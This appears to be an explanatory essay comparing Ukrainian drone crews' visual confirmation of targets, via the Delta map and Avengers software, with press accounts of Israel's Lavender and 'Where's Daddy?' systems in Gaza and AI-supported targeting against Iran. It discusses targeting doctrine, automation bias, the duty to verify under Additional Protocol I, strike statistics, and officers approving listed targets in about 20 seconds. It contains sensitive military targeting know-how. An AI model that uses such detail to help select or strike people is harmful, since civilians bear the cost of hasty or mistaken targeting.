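# Visual confirmation of targets in Ukraine compared with machine-generated target lists

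## From finding a target to striking it: the steps and the terms

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and matching a weapon to it. Before an attack, someone has to establish that the person or object is a lawful target and is still where the attacker believes it to be. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian forces have usually established both through visual confirmation, which means that a drone crew or a spotter sees the target shortly before or during the strike. The drone crew watches through a live video feed. A spotter is a soldier or crew who observes a target for someone else's weapon and reports where the shots land.

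By contrast, according to press reports, software produced long lists of targets in Israel's campaign in Gaza and in the American campaign against Iran in 2026, and people approved some of those targets in seconds. Such software is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject.

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, gives an example of the Ukrainian method in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator has thirty live drone feeds open in Vezha, the video part of Ukraine's shared battle map, Delta. Software called Avengers finds a probable vehicle in another crew's video, and an alert flashes beside that feed. A person looks at the picture, identifies the object and puts it on the map with its coordinates, the time, an image and the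 name of the user reporting it. The vehicle is in the unit's own area, the local commander has already delegated authority to attack, and another crew has a weapon that can reach it. Anyone who doubts the identification can open the image or message the crew that filmed it.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, summarizes an April 2024 *+972 Magazine* report on Lavender, an Israeli system for recommending people as targets. According to the magazine, the software rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and listed everyone above a threshold as an operative of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An officer then checked only that the person was male before adding him to the target list. A second program reportedly tracked the man and alerted operators when he reached his home, and an attack followed. Wolf uses the account only as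 an illustration and notes that its factual basis is disputed.

Both processes begin with software. The Ukrainian operator then judges an image of what the weapon will hit, while the officer in the Gaza account judges data about a man who is somewhere else.

### The steps

Both kinds of strike go through roughly the same steps: detecting a possible target, identifying it, nominating it, verifying it, approving the attack, striking, and assessing the result. Armed forces divide and name these steps differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on the subject, has a six-phase planning cycle that includes a shorter sequence for carrying out attacks: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The steps can also overlap. Once an object is on the Delta map, a reconnaissance crew can keep watching it while an analyst refines the identification and a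 strike crew checks whether the object is in range.

Detection means noticing that something is there. Software now does part of this work because people can't watch every video feed. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that the Avengers software identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. If that figure is right, people have to find the other 30 per cent.

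Identifying a target means deciding what it is. A person can draw on knowledge of the place and a sense of what would be odd there. In the Center for European Policy Analysis's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a drone specialist named Volkov says that trees can confuse the algorithms and that software sometimes mistakes a glinting puddle for a vehicle. A person can also leave the question open and mark the object on the map as "unknown". The American manual's definition of positive identification allows identification by electronic signals and friend-or-foe systems as well as by sight.

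Wolf divides this step into classification and identification. Classification means deciding whether somebody belongs to a class that the attacker may lawfully target, such as the members of an armed group. Identification, in Wolf's narrower sense, means deciding whether this is the particular person or building that the attacker is after. Soldiers who meet a target face to face normally need only one of these. They need to classify him if they may attack any member of the group, and to identify him if they may attack only one particular man. A system that draws names from a database needs both, because somebody must first place the man in the class and later establish that the man at a certain address is the man on the list. Either judgement can be wrong, and a mistaken identification can kill a civilian even if the classification was correct.

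Nomination means proposing a target before anyone has approved an attack on it. In American practice, a planned target moves through a series of lists, from early candidates to a prioritised list that the commander approves. A human nominator can explain why hitting a target would serve the commander's purpose, or decide that it would not. When software nominates targets, that reasoning may be missing or hard to see, and the number of candidates no longer depends on the number of analysts.

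Verification means checking a candidate target against the evidence and the law. A person can find out how old the information is, open the material behind the entry, look for signs that civilians use the building, and see whether it is on the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. A Joint Chiefs of Staff manual separates two checks. Validation tests a candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. In vetting, which is optional, intelligence agencies review whether analysts have understood the target correctly. The manual advises against vetting every target because this would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases, so the shortage of checkers predates the current software.

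A commander decides whether to approve a strike by weighing the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and can refuse, wait or choose a smaller weapon. American doctrine forbids basing that decision on a numerical casualty estimate alone. According to Andreasen, Ukrainian forces delegate much of the authority to the lowest-level commander able to act.

The most useful thing a person can do during a strike is stop it. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, recounts a case from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. A pilot had already released a weapon at a radar site, noticed a church nearby, and steered the weapon into the woods. This was possible only because the pilot could see the target and still steer the weapon. Someone who sends a missile to a stored coordinate, with no view of the place, cannot notice such a reason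 to divert it.

The last step, assessment, establishes whether the weapon hit and what it hit. A crew with a drone overhead may know within moments. Assessment records should show which way of working makes fewer mistakes, but armies do not necessarily keep them in a usable form. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, the retired American general Mark Odom observes that US divisions on exercise do not record battle damage separately for planned targets and for those they find on the day, so they cannot tell which process produced a given result.

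### Planned targets and targets that have just appeared

All Western doctrine makes the distinction Odom has in mind, between deliberate and dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, the attacker knows a target exists and prepares an attack on it, either for a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. Some are already on file but had no attack scheduled, and others were unexpected.

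The evidence behind an attack depends partly on how long the target stays in place. A bridge or a headquarters building does not move, so analysts can spend months compiling a folder of images, functions, aiming points and casualty estimates, and the attack then rests mostly on these stored records. No such folder exists for a howitzer that comes out of a treeline for ten minutes. The attacker relies largely on what somebody can see, and that information is soon worthless if nobody keeps watching. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same general standards of care apply to both kinds of target, but analysts may describe a newly found target in less detail before the attack.

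The obvious danger with newly appeared targets is haste. Quéguiner cites findings from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that American estimates of civilian harm generally worked well for pre-planned strikes but poorly for what he calls emerging targets, where there was no time to make them properly. With planned strikes, the danger is that the information will be out of date by the time of the strike, even after months of preparation. On 28 February 2026 American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, draw on press reports and a former intelligence analyst's testimony to argue that the strike relied on a database entry that staff knew was out of date. According to the analyst, internal rules called for a fresh review of developed targets every three to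 five years, but many records had not had one.

Military doctrine is not settled on whether someone must look at a planned target again before striking it. Under the American manual, crews confirm earlier decisions about planned targets as they carry out the attack. In the reservations printed with NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2022), Italy maintains that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification at the execution stage. On that reading, the identification of a planned target can rest on earlier work.

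The categories also overlap. Odom reports that in repeated exercises, divisions dropped their deliberate plan on the day and struck what they found. A list of names involves both categories, because each man is selected in advance but moves about, so a person or a machine has to find him before the attack. Even so, much of the fighting in Ukraine is against vehicles and soldiers that have just come into view, while the reported lists from Gaza and Iran contain many people and buildings chosen beforehand. Part of the difference between the methods therefore comes from the kinds of target involved and would exist without AI.

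### Relying on a machine too much, or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of error that follow from it.

A commission error means acting on a machine's wrong advice. Their study includes the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system that involved no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Those who used the system's figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty, despite substantial evidence of the fault.

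An omission error occurs when a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried out its Autopilot in 2016 and admitted to driving past motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver who had been watching a film died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is correct, or more reliable than the alternative. A harmless example is a driver who ignores a navigation app's accurate warnings of traffic jams because it once chose a bad route. In war, algorithm aversion can do harm. Kahn and colleagues include a case of bias against automation involving AEGIS, the US Navy's air-defence system.

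In targeting, an officer who approves a wrongly listed name makes a commission error. A drone operator who overlooks a family beside a vehicle, because the software drew a box only around the vehicle, makes an omission error. An operator who dismisses a correct alert after a morning of false alerts triggered by puddles may be showing algorithm aversion. Applying these terms depends on knowing how accurate the machine is, which outsiders rarely do. They can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether an officer who accepts nearly every recommendation is biased or has a very good system.

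### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The article sets no minimum time for verification and does not require live video.

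The United States and Iran signed the protocol but did not ratify it, and Israel never signed. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably still part of customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties.

Most of the argument is about the word "feasible", which states commonly read as what is practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. In Wolf's analysis, an army may count review time, the time a person spends judging whether one target may be attacked, as a military disadvantage because longer reviews mean that the same staff get through fewer targets, but it must weigh this against the civilian lives that a longer check would save. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot then use the shortage as an excuse. This objection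 is stronger for strikes from a planned list than for strikes on a gun that may be gone in minutes, because the attacker generally sets the pace when working from a list. Quéguiner adds that attackers must update their information if time has passed between the planning and the attack, and must seek more when in doubt.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all public information about either method comes from people with a stake in it or people whom outsiders cannot question. Andreasen's article for the Modern War Institute argues that the US Army should license Delta, and takes its performance figures for Avengers from the Ukrainian ministry. He writes that he observed elements of the system during his posting, but his opening scene gives no date or unit. *AI-Powered Battle Network*, published by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports 130,000 "verified" targets in Delta;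 both the count and the term "verified" are official. Drone units give reporters interviews and photographs, and they also compete for donations and recruits. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, quotes two Ukrainian soldiers with the call signs "Kasper" and "Whiskas", one of whom insists that a human must identify the threat before software helps with the targeting. The quote is good evidence of what a pilot thinks is right, but weaker evidence of what crews do in difficult conditions.

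The accounts of Lavender rely largely on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By contrast, the official position, set out in an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, is that the army confines AI to early intelligence gathering and that later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. Even less evidence is available for Iran. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, relies on media reports for the role of the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, and calls public discussion of such tools mostly vague. The US Department of Defense had issued no official statement on Minab when Woodcock and Dorsey wrote in July 2026.

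## How Ukrainian drone crews and spotters confirm a target

The Ukrainian crew that strikes a vehicle is often not the crew that found it. How well the target is confirmed depends on what each person involved could see and how long before the strike they saw it.

### From a video feed to the shared map

*Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, traces Delta to Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that was trying out reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists in 2014. The drones found targets, but the information reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. The volunteers built a shared digital map to speed this up. The army largely kept to paper maps and radios until the invasion of 2022. Yurii Myronenko, the deputy defence minister for innovation,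 told Epstein (2025) in an interview for *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* that about 90 per cent of combat units were actively using Delta.

In Andreasen's example for the Modern War Institute, the operator has picked his video feeds by unit and area, so he knows which crew is flying each drone and where. When the software flags a probable vehicle, Andreasen writes, the operator classifies it "only to the level the evidence supports", which may mean "howitzer" or just "car". If he can make out wheels and a roof under a net but no gun barrel, he should enter "car", and someone with a better angle can refine it later. Andreasen describes this as the normal workflow, but he cites no written rule and gives no figures for how often a tired operator enters more than the picture shows.

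Many map entries start with a person rather than an alert. David Kirichenko, a journalist writing for CEPA, describes operators behind the front who watch live video from Mavics (small commercial quadcopters) and mark Russian positions on the map by hand. They also mark areas where they suspect troops are hiding.

Méheut and Konovalova saw the two methods combined in the underground command post of Ukraine's First Separate Assault Regiment. On the live video, green frames marked Russian equipment, blue marked Ukrainian forces, and orange marked cases where the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame then marked a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. A duty officer typed the soldier's coordinates into a computer, and a diamond appeared on the map of every nearby unit. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air.

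The record behind such a diamond makes it useful for confirmation. A Delta entry can hold details of the latest sighting, earlier observations of the same object and its current status. An officer showed the New York Times reporters the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed the time of the first sighting, the number of Ukrainian attacks on it and the units that made them. The next crew can avoid wasting a drone on a gun that is already wrecked, and a commander can check how old the last sighting is before committing a scarce weapon.

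A confirmed vehicle may drive off after the reconnaissance drone turns away, while its symbol stays on the map. Andreasen lists stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications and decoys among the problems that American units should practise handling if they adopt a system like Delta.

The local commander then decides whether to attack, using the delegated authority that Andreasen describes. Commanders set priorities, boundaries and restrictions beforehand. Higher headquarters can see the entry and redirect the effort, but the local commander doesn't have to wait for them. This may be truer of the better units than of the whole army. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* cites several military insiders who complain of top-down decision-making and say junior officers fear punishment for going against a superior.

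The same article describes Target Hub, a Delta module for matching targets with weapons, which Ukraine's 8th Corps says it pioneered. A scout or drone operator enters a target they have seen, the module shows which friendly units could hit it, and a commander assigns the task to one of them. The corps' Kursk Grouping tested the module in combat for two months. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the module also shows which targets someone is already dealing with, so that neighbouring units do not attack the same one. Target Hub removes paperwork between the observer and the strike crew, but it does not add another look at the target, so a wrong classification would reach the crew just as quickly as a correct one.

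### The people in and around a crew

Andreasen describes a system made up of a pilot, a navigator or observer, an analyst, an engineer, electronic warfare support, a battle captain and an intelligence cell. The pilot flies the drone and has the closest view of the target, but a narrow one. The navigator follows the route on a map, checks the map against landmarks in the video, and talks to the command post while the pilot flies. An engineer prepares the aircraft and its weapon. These people are normally close enough to speak to each other, so a navigator who thinks the pilot has the wrong house can say so.

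The analyst, who often works somewhere else, can compare today's picture with last week's and draw on other sources such as radio intercepts. The commander of the assault regiment's post told Méheut and Konovalova of a case in which scattered sightings of soldiers and equipment meant little individually but together revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. An electronic warfare team may also recognise a transmitter that looks unremarkable on video. In such cases the analyst has inferred the target, and the pilot who arrives over it may see only trees and has to trust the analyst about what is under them.

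*Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post*, a December 2024 Michigan Public report from near Pokrovsk, describes a duty officer with the call sign "Pip" who watches 16 to 18 feeds from drone pilots at once. He helps the pilots find targets and coordinates them with the infantry. His work is similar to that of an American "battle captain", the officer who runs a command post during a shift. He sees much more of the battlefield than any pilot, but he can give each feed only a fraction of his attention.

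Some formations have put these people in one place. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Drone Coordination Center Strengthens Defense of Pokrovsk* (2026) describes a centre where crews, analysts and operators from the ground forces, the navy, the National Guard and other branches work together. The corps credits the centre with faster detection and more accurate strikes but gives no measurements.

Before launching, the strike crew also has to check that it has the right explosive and enough time. If the reconnaissance crew stops watching during these checks, the strike crew launches without current information about the target.

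### What the shooter sees, and until when

An FPV drone gives the strike crew its own view of the target. The pilot launches towards coordinates supplied by someone else, and the camera shows fields and roads for most of the flight. The target comes into view only near the end, some minutes after the reconnaissance crew saw it. The pilot can still turn away at any moment before impact, as long as the signal holds.

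The view through the second camera matters because a target can move after being logged. The soldier on the tree line was running when the duty officer logged him, so he was no longer at those coordinates when the drones arrived, and the pilots had to find him again. The first drone missed. The duty officer then sent the strike location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units, which gave them a newer position and a picture of what they were looking for.

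Software can hold the drone on course if jamming breaks the link in the last seconds. But Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to fly the whole attack by hand, because their hit rate is higher that way and they notice when the software has locked on to the wrong object.

A bomber drone carries both a camera and a weapon and does not have to crash into its target, so the same people can watch the target before, during and after a strike. The crews near Pokrovsk flew five-bladed drones about the size of a small lawnmower, armed with home-made bombs. The drones hovered at night over fields and abandoned farmhouses, with infrared cameras that show the heat of a body against snow. One pilot sent back a picture of a Russian soldier creeping towards the Ukrainian lines. The command post watched the bomb fall and explode, then saw the man lying still. Neither an FPV pilot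 nor a gunner can follow a target this way alone. An FPV drone's picture ends when it explodes, so someone else has to look at the result.

An FPV pilot can swerve in the final second, however, but a bomber crew has to decide earlier because it can't steer a home-made bomb after dropping it. The crew can make up for this by waiting, since it is under less pressure while its drone hovers than a pilot whose drone is diving at a target. The drone's battery and the risk of being shot down limit how long the crew can wait.

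Artillery crews do not see the target they fire at. A spotter on the ground or a drone crew sends the coordinates, the gun fires, the observer reports where the shell landed, and the gunners correct their aim and fire again. The observer may watch the target throughout and can call off the next round, but not a shell already in flight. The gunners know only what the observer tells them about the target, and if the observation drone goes down they can carry on firing at the last coordinates. Digital tools have sped up this exchange, but the gunners still depend on the observer to see the target. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *“Prometheus” brings firepower* (2026) presents the corps' artillery system, which coordinates the guns in real time and tracks ammunition.

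Visual confirmation therefore varies with the weapon. When an FPV drone attacks a vehicle that a reconnaissance drone is still circling, two crews can see the target live. A bomber drone's crew may have only one view, but it is long and steady. A gun crew relies on the observer's view for as long as the observer is there.

### What the reported times measure

Ukrainian officers and officials have published striking figures for how much faster this process has become, but their measurements start and end at different points.

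| Who gave the figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yurii Myronenko, deputy defence minister, November 2025 | Detection of the target | Relay of the data for a strike | Up to 72 hours | About 2 minutes |
| Battalion chief of staff, Khartiia Corps, August 2026 | A unit reports the position | First artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 8th Corps, on Target Hub | Earlier: report goes up the chain. Now: target sighted | Earlier: decision comes back. Now: strike | Up to 3 days | "Minutes" |

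Myronenko's timing ends before any weapon is fired. Epstein's article opens with the broader statement that Ukrainian forces can spot, target and strike, often within two minutes. But Myronenko says in the same interview that a small FPV drone needs at least three minutes from launch to target, and a howitzer a few minutes from the order, if its crew is ready. A complete strike can fit within two minutes only when an armed drone is already in the air nearby. For weapons that reach hundreds of miles, planning and launch preparation alone can take half an hour to several hours.

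The New York Times figure comes from one officer in one battalion and applies to guns. It counts from the report of a position, so it leaves out the time needed to notice and identify the target. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, published the same day, presented it as a figure for drones, counted from detection.

Comparing the old and new figures also exaggerates the gain, because "up to" three days is the longest a unit had to wait under the old procedure, while the newer figures seem to describe an ordinary day when things go well. The old figures of twenty minutes and three days can both be true, since a battalion with its own gun nearby might fire after twenty minutes in the same month that another unit waited three days for a distant headquarters to approve a strike.

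The gain is probably still large, and most of it seems to have come from handling information faster. The 8th Corps says that under the old procedure, somebody wrote a target report, sent it up the chain of command and waited for a decision. Myronenko adds that the target had often moved in the meantime. With less delay, the crew is more likely to find what the observer saw. But somebody at each headquarters in the old chain could also have objected to the strike. It is unknown whether they often did, and if they mostly passed reports on without scrutiny, little protection has been lost.

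None of the three figures measures how long anyone spent reviewing the target. A four-minute detection-to-strike time might include three minutes of a pilot examining a vehicle, or ten seconds. Andreasen recommends that American exercises measure the time from detection to a "correct engagement decision". The Ukrainian figures don't measure whether the decision was correct.

### How many strikes a day

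The official count for 2026 is much higher than the figure of 2,800 a day that circulated in the spring. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) gives 200,218 confirmed drone hits for June, or more than 6,600 a day, up from 105,798 in January. Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026) reports 257,264 hits for October, about 8,300 a day. On 19 November the ministry put the total for the year so far at more than two million, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026).

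The lower figure comes from a late-February briefing by Myronenko, which Ukrinform covered in *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*. Mission Control is the part of Delta in which each crew enters its drone type, route and mission. Myronenko's figure included only effective missions recorded in the new module, and the rollout still had about six weeks left. January's total works out at around 3,400 hits a day, so 2,800 was probably an undercount even then.

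A "hit" in these statistics means that a drone struck its designated target. Averre points out that the target was not necessarily destroyed. The count covers soldiers, vehicles, weapons, shelters and Russian drones that Ukrainian drones shot down. Ukrainian units hit 408,000 Russian drones between the start of the year and late October, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони з початку року знешкодили 408 тисяч російських безпілотників* (2026). If the total includes all of those, roughly a fifth of the hits were on drones, which raise few of the questions about identity that a person or a car does. The ministry says the year's hits killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers.

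Specialists check the hits against video afterwards, and units earn points for them that they can exchange for equipment. Crews therefore have a good reason to report every success, but less reason to report strikes on the wrong target. The published totals have no category for these mistaken strikes.

The totals also leave out attacks that failed. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) reports the ministry's Mission Control figures of over 3 million strike missions and almost 3.6 million reconnaissance missions up to 1 October. Strike missions up to that date outnumbered verified hits by well over a million, even though the hits include aerial interceptions, which Mission Control counts separately. Each strike mission involved a decision to attack something, though not always a new target, since three drones may go after the same soldier.

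Ukraine's process handles far more targets each month than one targeting office could review by hand. Unlike a central list, it divides the work among many pilots. An FPV pilot attacks one target at a time and needs several minutes for each, so more strikes require more pilots, each of whom sees what he is about to hit. In June, Delta carried more than 75,000 video streams a day, about eleven for every recorded hit. One crew may fly many times a day, so the number of streams is not the number of crews, but the ratio is consistent with many people watching while only some strike at any moment.

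The work is less evenly spread in the command posts. A duty officer who follows 16 or 18 pilots is involved in all their strikes, and if drones increase faster than duty officers, he can give each strike less attention. The monthly number of hits grew almost two and a half times between January and October.

### Strikes without a live view

Ukraine also attacks targets that nobody is watching at the time, most notably deep inside Russia. Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, reported that Ukraine hit 240 targets in Russia and occupied territory in the first 48 days of 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones hit 240 targets in Russia and occupied territories* (2026) lists oil refineries, power substations and military airfields among them. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* gives two distant examples from 2024, a refinery about 900 miles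 east of Ukraine and the Olenya air base, roughly 1,200 miles to the north.

No reconnaissance drone circles overhead at that distance. Unless the attacking drone has a camera and a link that reaches home, the attackers depend on satellite images and other records collected before the launch. This matters less for a refinery, which doesn't move, though the number of workers there changes with the shift. Aircraft can leave an airfield during the hours that a slow drone takes to reach it. These strikes resemble those on planned targets in Gaza and Iran more than the hunt for a howitzer in a tree line.

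Strikes by the Rocket Forces and Air Force are a small part of the total by number. Militarnyi's *Syrskyi* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, the Rocket Forces carried out 228 strikes in February and the Air Force 104, while drones carried out 293,800 combat missions. But a missile carries far more explosive than an FPV drone, so the number of strikes is a poor measure of the harm a mistake could do.

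Nearer the front, crews sometimes attack a place because of what they believe is inside it. NDTV's *How Ukraine's Satellite Intelligence Move Is Saving Money, Time, Lives* describes a strike on a building that a Ukrainian unit took for a likely meeting point. Trees blocked the reconnaissance drone's view, but satellite sensors then picked up the thick metal frames of armoured vehicles, and the unit sent an attack drone. The vehicles were good evidence of a military presence, but not of who else was in the building. Crews face a similar limit with the shelters in the ministry's count and the places that Kirichenko's operators mark because soldiers might be hiding there. The pilot can see a roof or a dugout entrance live but can only assume that there are people under it.

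Satellite images also arrive later than drone video. UNITED24 Media, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that front-line units in a trial got them about fifteen minutes after they were taken, because the images bypassed several layers of review and approval. That is quick for satellite images, but a truck can drive a long way in fifteen minutes, so the crew needs to look again before it strikes anything that can move.

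Guns and rockets can fire at coordinates without an observer, and an FPV drone can lose its video feed on the way to the target. Terminal guidance may keep the drone on course after the feed is lost. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports a Ukrainian statement that drones found and struck aircraft this way after their signal failed. In that case, the pilot last saw the target before the link broke. Andreasen's warning that a drone that works perfectly can still hit the wrong place if the coordinate is stale or the identification is weak applies to such strikes.

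Mines are the largest exception to visual confirmation, and discussions of drone warfare seldom include them. By 1 October, Mission Control had logged almost 370,000 missions in which drones laid mines on roads and paths, about one for every eight strike missions. The crew can see the road where it leaves a mine but not who will come along a day or a month later, and no commander, analyst or pilot then decides whether to strike them.

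## How Israeli software reportedly produced target lists in Gaza

The most detailed account of the Israeli targeting software Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. He spoke to six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) notes that the magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' reports rest on the same testimony and do not confirm each other.

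In earlier wars, the officers said, the army used "human target" to mean a senior militant whom it could kill at home even if civilians were present. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was at home. Officers could do this by hand when there were only a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were, so it used software to identify them.

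### From surveillance data to a list of names

Lavender analyzed information that Israel had gathered through mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The army trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software identified features these men had in common and looked for them in everyone else. A person with several of these features got a high rating on the scale from 1 to 100.

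The army has not published the features Lavender uses. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, wrote a book that gives examples for a machine of this kind: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. The book does not name Lavender, but *Israel Built an 'AI Factory' for War. It Unleashed It in Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, lists nearly the same factors for Lavender itself and adds being named in Hamas files. Three people familiar with the systems described the scoring to Dwoskin, which makes it one of the better supported parts of the story.

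Some of these features probably became weaker evidence once the bombing began, because behaviour that was unusual in peacetime, and so perhaps suspicious, became common among civilians. People who flee their homes change address, and one of the officers said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife.

Someone has to decide how high a person's rating must be for that person to become a target. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," an intelligence commander known as "Col. Yoav" said of a similar machine in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. According to a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B., the threshold changed during the war. Superiors kept shouting for more targets, and on days when the officers had none left, they attacked at a lower threshold. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly,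 and the software began to list police officers and civil defence workers. The number of people listed kept changing, and 37,000 was its peak.

The choice of training data could have a similar effect. A source who had worked with the data science team said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on civil servants' phone habits will find more people with similar habits. He thought including these employees made the system more likely to select civilians by mistake when the army applied it to the whole population.

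### The ten per cent error rate

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found the software was right about each person's Hamas affiliation in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining why the software had chosen each person. The often repeated 10 per cent error rate comes from this check, which is public only through the officers' account.

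What the staff counted as a correct answer matters more than the size of the sample. If they checked 400 people, chance alone would usually move the result by no more than about three percentage points either way. The article describes the result in one place as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside the military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks. One source asked whether somebody who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, is an operative. If the checkers accepted such people as correct, more than 10 per cent of the names did not belong to fighters. The checkers presumably also relied on the army's own files, in which case an error in those files could have affected both the software's output and the check.

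The sample contained only people Lavender had selected, so it could not show how many militants the software missed. The result also may not apply to lists made with a lower threshold, because the people added would have the lowest scores on the list. The article mentions no new sample for those lists.

The 90 per cent figure also measures the accuracy of the list, not of the strikes. A strike on a correctly listed man could still go wrong if he had left the house or more people were inside than the army thought. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed, but nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

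### The check on each name

B. gave the best-known description of the human check. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," he said, adding that he did "dozens of them every day". He felt he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. The officers only had to check that the target was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list meant the software had probably made a mistake. B. said it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that officers listened to a call or a recording rather than looking at a picture.

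According to B., officers checked targets more thoroughly at first, but stopped after finding that the system was "getting it right" most of the time. They were not required to look at the raw intelligence.

This check could catch a phone that a militant had passed to his wife, but not one he had passed to his son or older brother. B. said that phones in the hands of other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The check also could not detect when Lavender had wrongly flagged a man who shared a militant's name and nickname, or a police officer whose pattern of calls resembled a fighter's. It took twenty seconds, but a much longer check of the same kind would have missed these errors too.

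The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., who was estimating his own working time. Other sources described the male-only check but did not say how long it took. A follow-up article in +972 Magazine later that month attributed the figure to "intelligence officers" and presented it as the time they took to sign off on a strike. But B. was describing only one stage, after which permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", meaning the expected harm to civilians. The figure therefore leaves out part of the human work behind a strike, though it does seem to include all the time B. spent considering whether the man was a lawful target.

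The sources date this practice to the early weeks of the war, but their dates don't quite agree. The general approval reportedly came about two weeks in. An officer called E. said that the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two. Another source said that the tracking lists grew a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, to include everyone Lavender had marked. By April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes. The sources attributed this partly to American pressure, and E. attributed it to a wish to save bombs.

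Two of the officers defended the practice. One argued that analysts' time was worth spending on senior commanders, and that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His point has some merit, since grieving or angry analysts also make mistakes, and nobody has published an error rate for analysts working by hand to compare with Lavender's. But the army could have used both, by having an analyst examine the evidence on each person the software proposed, though this would have produced fewer targets a day.

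### Finding the man at home

To locate the people on its target lists, the army used surveillance systems that linked each person to a family house, according to +972 Magazine. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once, and a targeting officer marked a house for bombing after an alert that the man was home. The officers said the army preferred to bomb homes because people were easier to find there, although most of the homes were not being used for military activity. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said such decisions did not go to senior officers.

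The magazine does not explain what kind of signal set off an alert. A soldier cited by The Washington Post said that the army obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes, by a method he would not describe. Face recognition software, he said, then compared them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared to be accurate. In Wolf's terms, such a photograph helps with identification but not with classification. Some soldiers worried about classification, because nobody had corroborated that the people in the pictures were still active members. Other people in the photographs may have been relatives, and the soldier said that commanders accepted that they would die too.

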